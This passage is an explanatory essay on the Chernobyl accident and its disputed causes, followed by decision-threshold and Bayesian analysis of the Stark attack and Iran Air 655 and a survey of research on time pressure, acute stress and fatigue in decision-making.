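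The operating reactivity margin measures how much control the rods in the core still provide, counted in standard rods. Unit 4 had 211 rods, and many partly inserted ones could add up to a margin of 15. At full power the margin was supposed to be 26 to 30. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once.

Most control rods had an absorbing section with 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, reactivity rose in the bottom of the core. The absorbing section reduced reactivity at the top, but the core was seven metres high, and its two halves could behave almost like separate reactors. The rods took 18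 seconds to go all the way in.

The danger therefore depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations, made after the accident, in which an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods quickly cut reactivity by a large amount. With 15 rods, it cut reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds. With 7, reactivity increased for the first eight seconds.

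### The test

If the plant lost its outside power supply, the backup diesel generators for the cooling pumps would need time to start. Engineers wanted to find out whether a turbine, as it slowed down, could power the pumps for 40 to 50 seconds. Attempts since 1982 had failed, and Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without passing this test. The plant scheduled another attempt for 25 April 1986, just before a maintenance shutdown.

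| Time | What happened | Power (megawatts of heat) | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | The crew began to reduce power | 3,200 (full power) | 31 |
| 07:10 | The computer recorded a margin below the limit | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | The crew disconnected the emergency cooling, and the grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay | About 1,600 | 16.8 (at 15:20) |
| 23:10 | The power reduction resumed | About 1,600 | 26 |
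| 26 April, 00:28 | Power collapsed as the crew switched control systems | From about 500 to 30 | Unknown |
| 01:03 | The crew steadied the reactor | 200 | Unknown |
| 01:22:30 | The computer saved data on the reactor's state | 200 | 6 to 8, calculated after the accident |
| 01:23:04 | The test began | 200 | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button | 200 | |

The grid controller's delay pushed the test into the early hours, when people tend to be less alert, and a new shift took over at midnight. The delay did not itself cause the xenon problem, because by 22:00 the xenon from the first power cut was mostly gone and the reactivity margin was almost back to its starting level.

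The fall in power at 00:28 did much more damage. To bring the reactor back to 200 megawatts while xenon was building up, the crew withdrew rods until almost all were at the top of the core. They also started the last two of the eight main pumps, as the test plan required. When the test began, the crew cut off steam to the turbine. The four pumps it was powering slowed down, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 35 seconds.

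Three seconds after the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel tubes burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's heavy cover plate. The control rods stopped before they were fully in.

### Did the shutdown cause the explosion?

In the 1986 account, power began to rise about ten seconds before anyone pressed the shutdown button, and the shutdown came too late to stop it. The Shteynberg commission found no rise before the button was pressed and no instrument readings that called for action. It concluded that the shutdown itself had started the runaway. It could not establish why the operator pressed the button.

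INSAG was more cautious, saying that the loss of water flow had probably added some reactivity and that the control rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". The computer modelling was inconclusive. Three Soviet models put the surge at 3.5, 9 and about 80 times the starting power, and none of them reproduced the alarms within three seconds. But INSAG argued that the exact trigger mattered less than the fact that a shutdown system could have been the trigger.

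Some Soviet experts had identified the rods as a cause before the meeting in Vienna. On 1 May 1986, V. P. Volkov, who led research on RBMK safety at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, blamed the design of the core and rods in a letter to the institute's director. Experts from the power ministry listed the rods among the causes at the end of May. In June an official science council nevertheless attributed the accident to staff errors alone, and the Soviet delegation in Vienna did not mention the rod fault. Soviet experts acknowledged it publicly in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested a similar explanation. INSAG had written its first report without this evidence.

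### The accusations of 1986

The crew had disconnected the emergency cooling system so that it would not start by accident during the test. INSAG-1 called this a violation of a safety principle but accepted that it played no part in the explosion. By 1992 INSAG knew that the chief engineer could authorise the disconnection and had done so. The panel still objected that the crew had run the reactor for about 11 hours without a vital safety system, mostly while waiting for Kiev to let them continue reducing power. The Shteynberg commission did count the disconnection as a violation, because another part of the plant's instructions required the system to be ready, though the crew could not have followed both instructions.

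INSAG-1 stated that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told it, and in 1992 it reported that no such limit had existed. The plant's instructions required the crew to reduce power to between 200 and 300 megawatts after certain grid faults. INSAG thought there should have been a limit, and the Soviet authorities introduced one after the accident.

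The crew had switched off the turbine trip, an automatic system meant to shut down the reactor when the second turbine stopped. INSAG-1 called this a key violation and wrote that the trip "would have saved the reactor". But the plant's procedures required the crew to switch it off at low power, and they had done so at 00:43, 40 minutes earlier than INSAG-1 reported. The trip would also have inserted the same faulty control rods into the same core. INSAG concluded in 1992 that it might simply have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner.

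INSAG-1 claimed that the operator had a printout showing half the required reactivity margin just before the test and went ahead anyway. The crew did break the rule, but the evidence that they knew it at the time has not held up. The computer saved the data to tape at 01:22:30 without calculating the margin, and staff at another plant, Smolensk, calculated it from the tape after the accident.

INSAG also withdrew or softened several smaller accusations. No rule forbade running all eight pumps, although the crew let some of them exceed their flow limits. The crew had failed to reset one protection against low water in the tanks that separate steam from water, but a second one still worked. INSAG-1 had blamed the collapse in power at 00:28 on an operator's mistake, but INSAG-7 described its cause as unknown. The Shteynberg commission wrote in one passage that the engineer had been too slow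 to correct an imbalance, but in another that the automatic control had switched off for an unknown reason.

### What the crew could not have known

The crew had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from about 4,000 measurements, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG and about five minutes according to the Soviet reports. Both times were too slow for a reactor whose state was changing quickly, and the computer had become unreliable that night. An operator could instead have worked out the margin by reading the position of each partly inserted rod, correcting for an uneven scale and adding up the results. The crew probably knew that the margin was shrinking as xenon built up, but not by how much.

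The operators also did not know what the margin was for. Their instructions treated it as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, without explaining that a low margin made the steam effect stronger or that it could turn a shutdown into a surge. The margin was missing from the instructions' list of important quantities to control and from their section on planned shutdowns.

Engineers had found the rod fault in late 1983, when they started up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4. In December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the chief designer told all plants of this type that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. Nobody added this limit to the operating instructions, and the designer did not correct the rods. Even the limit might not have been enough,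 because according to the commission, a crew could have complied with it at a margin of only 3 to 5.

The notice went to every plant, so somebody at Chernobyl may have read it. INSAG and the Shteynberg commission both treat the control-room crew as unaware of the danger. That is the most likely reading, but it does not clear the plant's management.

A 1975 accident at Leningrad had also given a warning. Fuel overheated in a reactor of the same type, which the crew had been running with a margin well below 15. A commission afterwards called for a faster emergency shutdown system. Officials publicly blamed a badly made fuel tube, and nobody told the Chernobyl operators the real causes. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise not received the warning from Davis-Besse.

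### The faults that remain

INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame to the designers but still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and it criticised two decisions in particular.

The test plan called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts, but the crew changed it on the spot and went ahead at 200, with the reactor in a condition nobody had planned for. INSAG wrote that they "did not stop and think". This criticism does not rely on hindsight, because the crew knew that the power was far below the plan and that they had struggled to restore it. The Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but this is less certain because nobody had done the calculations.

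The crew also withdrew almost all the rods. INSAG argued that this was dangerous even without the graphite problem, because a rod that starts at the very top of the core travels for some time before it absorbs many neutrons, and that any responsible crew should have avoided it by instinct. But the designers had never set a rule for rod positions, and the staff believed a margin of 15 was enough however they arranged the rods.

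The best moment to stop was probably just after the power collapsed at 00:28. The instructions required a reactivity margin equivalent to 30 control rods before a crew could restart a reactor that had been shut down briefly from below half power, and the margin at midnight was about 24. But if the collapse was only a partial reduction, the crew were allowed to raise the power again. The instructions defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power without specifying neutron or thermal power. The neutron power reading was zero for about five minutes, while the thermal power reading was about 30 megawatts. The Shteynberg commission could not decide whether the crew had broken the rule.

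The Shteynberg commission thought that from about 00:30 the emergency system could not have been used without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. INSAG-1 insisted that the operator should have shut the reactor down the moment the margin was too low. If the commission was right, a crew that discovered the low margin at 01:00 and obeyed the rule by shutting down would have set off much the same accident.

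### Dyatlov's defence

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, was the most senior person on duty that night and spent four years in prison for his part in the accident. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blamed the accident entirely on the reactor's design. He argued that running at low power broke no rule, and that the crew overlooked the reactivity margin because they had no instrument to show it. He thought the reactor would have exploded even if they had called off the test and pressed the shutdown button.

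Dyatlov pointed out that the computer's low reading at 07:10 the previous morning left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, and that counting them would have brought the margin above 15. According to the operator's log, the calculation was indeed unreliable. The Shteynberg commission still assumed that staff had deliberately ignored the limit for several hours, but it did not think this had contributed to the accident.

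Dyatlov (1995) replied to INSAG-7 in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*. He said he had put 700 megawatts in the plan only because he expected to test safety valves that needed a lot of steam. After the power collapsed, he said, he chose 200 megawatts because it was enough for the turbine test, whereas INSAG believed the crew could not reach the planned level. INSAG's version is more plausible, because xenon was building up and so few control rods were left to withdraw. Even in Dyatlov's version, he changed the plan in the middle of the night without a review.

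He also estimated the crew's contribution. They were allowed to run with a margin of 15 rods and had about 8, so they were responsible for seven missing rods. Using a published estimate, he calculated that seven rods added 0.14 percentage points to the reactivity the core would gain if its water turned to steam. That gain was already 2.5 to 3 per cent, so the crew had increased it by only about a twentieth.

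That calculation covers only the steam effect. In the studies the Shteynberg commission cites, a shutdown first reduced reactivity at a margin of 15 rods but increased it at 7, so the low margin may have mattered a great deal. Dyatlov answered that a shutdown system should work at any margin, and that no operator could have expected otherwise.

The commission partly supported him on this. It described a reactor at full power with a legal margin of 26, whose automatic systems cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts after a fault. Within about an hour, xenon could reduce the margin below 15 without any action by the crew, and any attempt to shut down could then have had the same result as on 26 April.

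Dyatlov also said that the operator pressed the button calmly, because the work was finished. He had an interest in saying so, but he named two other witnesses, and his account fits the commission's finding that power was steady until then. He added that the alarms could have come almost four seconds after the button press, because the computer recorded times only to the nearest second. That delay would bring the models closer to the instrument readings.

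### Production pressure and safety culture

In INSAG-1 the panel introduced the term safety culture, meaning the priority that an organisation and its staff give to safety in practice, and found that the plant's staff lacked it. By 1992 the panel thought the designers, the ministries and the regulator lacked it too. Until 1984 the regulator had been part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

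The Shteynberg commission reported that psychologists had compared the Chernobyl staff with those of other Soviet plants and found them "no better, but no worse." The plant had treated the test as purely electrical and left it to electrical specialists, although the test changed the power supply to the reactor's main pumps. INSAG-1 reported that the station's safety group had not formally approved the test.

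According to the Shteynberg commission, bonuses and penalties at Soviet plants encouraged staff to put electricity production ahead of safety. The reactor's design also favoured production. A sudden complete shutdown was unacceptable, according to the design documents, where a plant supplied much of the local grid, so the control system was built to reduce power gradually in most emergencies. An early design gave the control rods absorbing sections long enough to cover the whole core, but in the final version most of these sections were shortened to five metres.

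Production pressure helps explain why the crew waited nine hours at half power for the grid controller. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to carry on after 00:28, because the reactor was about to shut down for maintenance and stopping early would have lost almost no electricity. The commission blamed a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what. The goal here was a test that the plant had been trying to complete since 1982, and giving up would have meant waiting for another shutdown.

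## How sure must someone be before a step that cannot be undone?

Holding back can be dangerous. A captain who holds his fire may lose his ship, whereas the Chernobyl crew could have called off their test and tried again at the next maintenance shutdown. How sure someone should be before acting depends on how bad it would be to act wrongly and how bad it would be to hold back wrongly. The threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

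### The decision threshold

Suppose a captain sees an aircraft approaching and thinks there is a probability p that it is attacking. If he fires and it is harmless, he causes a loss W. If he holds his fire and it is attacking, he suffers a loss M. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W and holding back has one of p × M. Firing is the better choice when

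p × M > (1 − p) × W, or, rearranged, p > W / (W + M).

The decision threshold, or how sure someone must be before acting, is W / (W + M), where W is the harm of acting wrongly and M is the harm of wrongly holding back. It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.9 when acting wrongly is nine times worse.

This rough illustration counts only deaths and weights them equally. Firing on Iran Air 655 killed 290 people. A year earlier, an attack on the frigate USS Stark had killed 37. A captain who expected to lose 37 people would need p to exceed 290 / (290 + 37), or about 0.89. If he expected to lose his whole crew, assumed to be 350, the threshold would be 290 / (290 + 350), or about 0.45. He could then reasonably fire even if he thought the aircraft was slightly more likely to be harmless than hostile. Both figures assume that his missiles would certainly stop an attacker. The second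 also assumes that an attack would certainly sink the ship and kill everyone aboard. If the chance of that were only 50%, M would fall to 175 and the threshold would rise to 0.62.

The loss a captain expects from firing by mistake also depends on what he thinks the aircraft could be. If he is certain that it is a fighter, the worst he expects from a mistake is the death of its two-man crew and a diplomatic crisis. On deaths alone, his threshold for firing falls to 2 / 352, or below 1 per cent. The false F-14 report aboard the Vincennes therefore made an attack seem more likely and also lowered the apparent death toll of a mistake by nearly 290.

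### The ship that did not fire

The crew of the Stark made the opposite mistake on 17 May 1987. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its aircraft were attacking ships in the Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article on the Stark attack, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither side had attacked an American warship. The Americans regarded Iraq as almost an ally.

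According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released in part, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer running the combat centre at about 20:15 to watch an Iraqi Mirage fighter closely, because recent flights had been coming farther south. The ship's radar picked it up at 20:58. The officer assumed it would fly past, and his team got ready to collect data for a form they would have to file afterwards. At about 21:03, with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait."

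Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and at first nobody in the combat centre noticed. Its pilot launched one missile at about 21:07 and another a minute later. The officer saw the turn at about the time of the first launch and ordered warnings, which went out at 21:08. Both missiles hit at about 21:09. The crew never fired a weapon. Iraq called the attack unintentional, and the Pentagon thought the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship or a tanker.

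The crew had good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger, but they did not revise it when the evidence changed. The fighter's radar had locked on to the ship for several seconds at about 21:02, before the officer refused the warning. They also neglected steps that they could easily have reversed. Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, and while they waited, they turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards them, and the precautions did no harm.

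If only deaths counted, a captain who expected an attack to kill 37 of his men should have fired at a single pilot when the chance of an attack was above 1 in 38, or about 2.6 per cent. Nobody in the Gulf would have accepted that rule, because shooting down a friendly country's aircraft would also have been a political disaster, so W must include more than deaths.

### What changed after the Stark

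The next day, the White House told Iraq and Iran that American forces would fire on aircraft "flying in a pattern which indicates hostile intent" unless the pilots made their intentions known, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ship Deaths at 28; Iraq, Iran Warned*. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may use force. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the Vincennes inquiry that the revision emphasised that ships "do not have to be shot at before responding". A September 1987 notice told pilots in the region to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, but few airlines changed their routes.

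Captains already had the legal authority to fire first when the Stark was hit. The orders then in force included the words "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," and Sharp thought they had been sufficient for the crew to defend themselves. The main changes afterward were in emphasis and in what captains had reason to fear. Sharp wrote that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership", and any captain who followed the case could see the consequences of waiting too long. According to a passage quoted in a U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement, Fogarty's team listed the thought of the Stark among the human factors behind the decision to fire on Iran Air 655.

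If captains' information stays the same, a lower threshold for firing will produce fewer cases like the Stark and more like Iran Air 655. Only better information can reduce both. The same article argues that no written rule can specify exactly when a captain should fire, because nobody can anticipate every situation.

### How a few reports add up

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change as evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attacker is to produce that evidence than a harmless aircraft is.

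How sure someone can be depends partly on how likely an attack was to begin with, and the Vincennes file gives some guidance on that. Iranian F-14s had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the eight days before the shootdown, and the inquiry recorded no attack by any of them. Ten civilian flights were due to leave the airfield on 3 July. But eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from there during the battle in April, and one kept closing on an American cruiser until the ship's missiles damaged it. An attack was therefore more likely during a gunfight than on an ordinary morning. The example below assumes a starting probability of 10 per cent, treats every harmless aircraft as an airliner, and uses assumed ratios throughout.

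| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10% |
| Flying towards the ship and not answering | 2 | 18% |
| No radar signals | 1/2 | 10% |
| Military transponder code (false) | 5 | 36% |
| Descending (false) | 5 | 74% |
| The same descent, reported again and counted as new | 5 | 93% |

The true evidence leaves the probability unchanged. The false code does not raise it past the 0.45 threshold, but the false descent raises it well above. Counting the descent twice raises it past even 0.89. If a man repeats what he has just heard on the voice circuit, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability, but someone who hears both voices may easily mistake them for two observations.

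With the true altitude, if a steady climb is five times more likely from an airliner than from an attacker, the probability that the aircraft is an attacker falls back to 10 per cent even with the false code included, and to about 2 per cent without it.

Crowe, who thought neither false report was decisive, wrote that Rogers had "every right to suspect" that the aircraft was part of the gunfight "until proved otherwise". On the figures above, that position requires a starting probability of at least 45 per cent, even if the climb is ignored, which is high for an aircraft leaving an airport that airliners also use.

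The Navy's guidance encouraged captains to believe this. A 1986 supplement to the orders for the Gulf warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would appear to operate normally until the last moment. A captain who took this literally would consider normal behaviour almost as likely from an attacker as from a harmless craft.

### The value of waiting

The threshold formula compares firing now with never firing. A captain can usually also wait for more information and then decide.

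The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the chance to learn more should make people slower to take a step they cannot reverse. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that somebody could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. Clearing it now cannot be undone, while waiting keeps both choices open. Clearing is therefore justified only if it is better than waiting, which is a stricter test than being better than preserving the forest for ever. The expected gain from being able to wait and learn is called quasi-option value, and finance has a closely related idea called option value.

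The same reasoning applies to the captain. Suppose he can wait for one more cue, such as an altitude check, that is right nine times in ten, but the delay gives a real attacker a 10 per cent chance of sinking the ship before the captain's missiles can stop it.

- If the aircraft is attacking, the cue is usually right and he fires late, with an expected loss of 35 lives. One time in ten the cue misleads him, he holds his fire, and he loses all 350. The average is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 350, or 66.5.
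- If the aircraft is harmless, the cue misleads him one time in ten and he kills 290 people. The average is 29.

If the probability of an attack is 74 per cent, as in the table, the expected loss is about 77 lives if he fires at once and about 57 if he waits. He should fire at once only if the probability is above about 80 per cent, compared with 45 per cent when he could not wait. If he counted the report twice, his estimate would rise to 93 per cent and he would wrongly conclude that there was no time to check.

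Doctors use a similar method. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test first between them. With the figures assumed for the ship, it is best to check first between about 9 and about 80 per cent.

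At Tenerife, one question to the tower would have settled the matter, so almost any doubt justified asking. At Chernobyl, postponing the test would have been most valuable before the crew had pulled out nearly all the control rods. The Soviet commanders tracking flight 007 risked only the escape of a suspected spy plane by checking again. For Rogers, waiting carried little risk at 20 miles, where he did wait, and much more at ten, though even then a glance at a console would have taken almost no time.

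The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive, and that delay can itself cause permanent harm. Its example is climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but the damage from warming cannot be undone either. Rogers was in a similar position, because a missile hitting his ship would have been as final as one hitting the airliner. The Stark's crew had several minutes to wait, but they learned very little in that time because they did not ask the pilot any questions.

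### Unknown probabilities and disputed weights

No captain works through these sums in a gunfight, and nobody has measured the figures they would need, such as how often an attacker descends or how often an airliner ignores a warning. The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same reports from the Vincennes and the descent counted once, a starting probability of 1 per cent rises to 20 per cent, while one of 30 per cent rises to 91 per cent, so two careful officers could hear the same reports and reach opposite decisions. The method is more useful beforehand, for deciding which checks a crew must make, and afterwards, for working out what someone would have had to believe to justify what they did.

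Counting every death equally is also a moral choice. Under the rules of engagement, a captain's primary responsibility was to defend his own ship. If he gives each crew member's life twice the weight of a passenger's, the threshold for the whole-ship case falls from 0.45 to 0.29. Others would say that killing passengers who never accepted any risk is worse than failing to save sailors who did, and giving the passengers double weight raises the threshold to 0.62. Some people reject such calculations because they think it is wrong to trade lives against one another. But they too must decide how much doubt is acceptable, unless they would forbid firing whenever any doubt remains.

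## What do time pressure, acute stress and fatigue do to decisions?

Calculations like these assume that a person gathers enough evidence and reads it correctly. Someone who is hurried, frightened or exhausted may do neither. Emergencies tend to combine these conditions, so investigators can rarely tell how much each one contributed to a disaster, but psychologists can study them one at a time.

### Time pressure

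The standard account of hurried choice is the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two answers. In this model, a person takes in evidence that favours the right answer on average but varies from moment to moment, and responds when the running total reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. *Duration discrimination*, which applies the model to judgments of time, treats the distance between the bounds as a measure of caution, since it sets how much evidence someone needs before answering. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* describes how the bounds move closer together when experimenters ask people to favour speed over accuracy.

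If the person starts midway between the bounds, the chance of an error is

1 / (1 + e^(va/s²)),

where v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, a is the distance between the bounds and s is the amount of noise. If the person starts nearer one answer, at a distance z from the wrong bound, it is

(e^(−2vz/s²) − e^(−2va/s²)) / (1 − e^(−2va/s²)).

In the example below v and s are both 1.

| Distance between bounds (a) | Starting point | Chance of error | Average time |
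|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Midway | 5% | 1.4 seconds |
| 1.5 | Midway | 18% | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | A quarter of the way from the wrong bound | 22% | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.5 | A quarter of the way from the wrong bound | 44% | 0.5 seconds |

Halving the distance to the bounds makes an unbiased person nearly three times faster and almost four times as likely to be wrong. A person who starts out expecting the wrong answer and then hurries does little better than a coin toss. Lowering the bounds, and so answering on less evidence, can still be the better choice when every second of waiting makes the outcome worse, which is why a captain should sometimes fire without another check.

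A wrong expectation can also distort how people process evidence. In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues had American students play a video game in which they were to shoot armed men and spare men holding harmless objects such as phones. With 630 milliseconds to respond, the students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Timothy Pleskac and colleagues later fitted the diffusion model to data from this kind of game. They found that the man's race mainly changed how evidence built up and had little effect on which choice people leaned towards at the start. This resembles the scenario fulfilment aboard the Vincennes.

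The model is well supported for quick choices. According to *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, neurophysiologists have found signs of a similar build-up in nerve cells involved in judging sensory information. But most of the experiments involve a single judgment that takes a second or two. The Soviet commanders in the Sakhalin case had ten minutes and were arguing about what counted as evidence, and the model doesn't describe that kind of argument.

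In experiments on longer choices, people change their method under time pressure. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that recorded each piece of information they looked at. With 25 seconds per choice, people mostly did the same things faster. With 15 seconds, they also skipped information and began comparing the gambles on one feature at a time, such as the likeliest outcome. The researchers' simulations suggested that this was sensible, because a careful method that runs out of time can do worse than a crude one that finishes. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 2008 that, under high time pressure, people judging which of several companies was the most successful also tended to rely on the single most useful clue that distinguished the companies.

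A simple rule can't be more reliable than the clue it uses. General Kornukov's count of jet trails was quick, but it could not distinguish a Boeing 747 from an RC-135. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find a better test.

### Acute stress

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of stress. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, adopts one by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which combines what a person thinks a situation demands, how well they think they can cope and how much coping matters to them. On this definition, stress depends on what people believe, so the Vincennes crew were under stress from an attack that was not happening.

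The best-known claim about stress is that a little improves performance and a lot harms it, so that performance plotted against stress forms an upside-down U. It goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose a white passage over a black one. On the easiest version of the task, mice learned faster with stronger shocks, and the upside-down U appeared only when the two passages were harder to tell apart. Later writers turned this into a general law of human performance, a much broader claim than the experiment supports.

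In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook proposed that as people become more aroused they use fewer of the cues around them, losing those at the edge of the task first. Losing cues would help when they are distractions and do harm when they matter, which would account for both sides of the U. A 1971 experiment by Gershon Weltman and colleagues fits the idea well. They put volunteers in a sealed chamber and let them falsely believe that the pressure was rising as if they were diving to 60 feet. The volunteers did as well as others at a task in front of them but missed more of the lights at the edge of their vision. Easterbrook's idea fits Captain Rogers watching the gunboats better than it fits the altitude reports, since altitude was central to the job of the man shouting them.

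Giora Keinan tested whether stress causes premature closure, meaning a decision made before all the options have been examined. In an experiment published in 1987, 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer that showed each possible answer only when they asked for it. Some were threatened with electric shocks, and some of those believed they could avoid the shocks by doing well. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at every option, and they went through the options less systematically, whether or not they believed they could avoid the shocks. There was no time limit, so the result shows that threat can cut a search short even without time pressure. However, the problems were word puzzles, and the students had never practised making quick and accurate choices in them.

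In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended the argument to groups and organisations with their threat-rigidity thesis. They argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on well-learned responses, and that authority moves towards the top. This can work when the threat is familiar, because the well-learned response is usually right, but in a new situation it keeps people using the wrong one. Weick used similar ideas about stress to explain Tenerife.

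The thesis was a synthesis of earlier studies, and experiments on groups have supported only part of it. In 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put management students through a business game and found that threatened groups used less information but did not concentrate control. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas studied pairs of US Navy trainees in 1991 and found that under stress both partners, whatever their rank, became more willing to accept the other's view. If that holds more widely, a stressed captain may be easier to persuade than people assume, but a stressed junior is more likely to give way, as Carlson did aboard USS Sides when he said nothing to Rogers.

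The average effects of stress in the laboratory are small. Researchers usually induce stress by having volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water, or give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets from 1,829 people and found that stress made decisions under uncertainty worse and more risk-seeking, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and almost zero in the others.

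Experiments on how acute stress affects risk-taking have produced mixed results. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two days each, using either ice water to induce stress or a harmless substitute. Stress did not change people's attitude to risk, their dislike of losses or the consistency of their choices. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, found in an experiment with 26 participants that stressed people gambled less two hours later, but only when they stood to gain. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) lists some experiments in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, others in which men became more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes. These mixed results suggest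 that any general effect of stress on risk-taking is weak.

The 2024 meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* tested whether stress makes people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. The researchers expected that it would, because an earlier meta-analysis had found such an effect. They screened 177 articles and found no consistent effect, which is a reason to be careful with the averages in older meta-analyses.

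Stress seems to affect the mental abilities that decisions depend on. In 2016, Grant Shields and colleagues combined the results of 51 studies, which had nearly 2,500 participants in total. They found that stress reduced working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, by about 0.20 standard deviations, and the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking by 0.30. Stress also improved the ability to stop a prepared action by 0.30, which makes it harder to explain a mistaken missile launch as a loss of self-control.

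### How far the laboratory resembles combat

Volunteers who put a hand in cold water in a stress experiment know that they can take it out, whereas soldiers and reactor operators cannot leave. Ethics committees now rightly prevent researchers from making volunteers fear for their lives, but in the early 1960s Mitchell Berkun and colleagues did this to US Army recruits. They staged an emergency aboard an aircraft, led the recruits to believe that it was about to ditch in the sea, and had them fill in forms about their belongings and the emergency instructions. The frightened recruits did worse on the forms than others who had no reason for alarm.

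Military training is a more acceptable way to study severe stress. In 2004 Charles Morgan and colleagues reported on more than 500 American service personnel in a survival course that includes a mock prison camp. Each went through a harsh interrogation with physical confrontation and a milder one without it. A day later, about 30 per cent could pick their harsh interrogator out of a live line-up, compared with about 62 per cent for the milder one. Both interrogations lasted around 40 minutes, so the trainees had plenty of time to see each interrogator's face. The gap is far larger than the effects of ice water. But the study tested memory for faces, so it is more useful for judging how far to trust what the Vincennes crew remembered than for explaining why they fired.

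Records of combat have the opposite problem, because stress always occurs alongside other possible causes of error. The National Academies' *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995) gives the example of American troops who fired on their own side in the 1991 Gulf War. Military analysts found many causes, including soldiers' poor grasp of where everyone was. Anxiety was thought to be another, but nobody could say how many of those shots calm soldiers would also have fired.

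The laboratory averages are therefore a reasonable lower limit on the effect of terror, but nobody has measured the upper limit. Training can reduce the effect, because people are less likely to feel unable to cope with a situation they have rehearsed.

### Fatigue

Tiredness is easier to study, because volunteers will stay awake for a night. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared its effects with those of alcohol. Forty people did a computer test of hand-eye coordination in two sessions, one in which they stayed awake for 28 hours and another in which they drank steadily until their blood alcohol reached 0.10 per cent. After 17 hours awake they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours they performed about as badly as they did at 0.10 per cent. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer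 found similar results in 2000 with a wider set of tests. People who get up at eight reach 17 hours awake at one in the morning, so these comparisons combine the effects of long hours awake and the body clock.

Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles on going without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of attention, when someone fails to respond to a signal, got much worse, by 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13, which could have been chance. A tired operator may therefore miss a warning light while still being able to solve a problem set out on paper.

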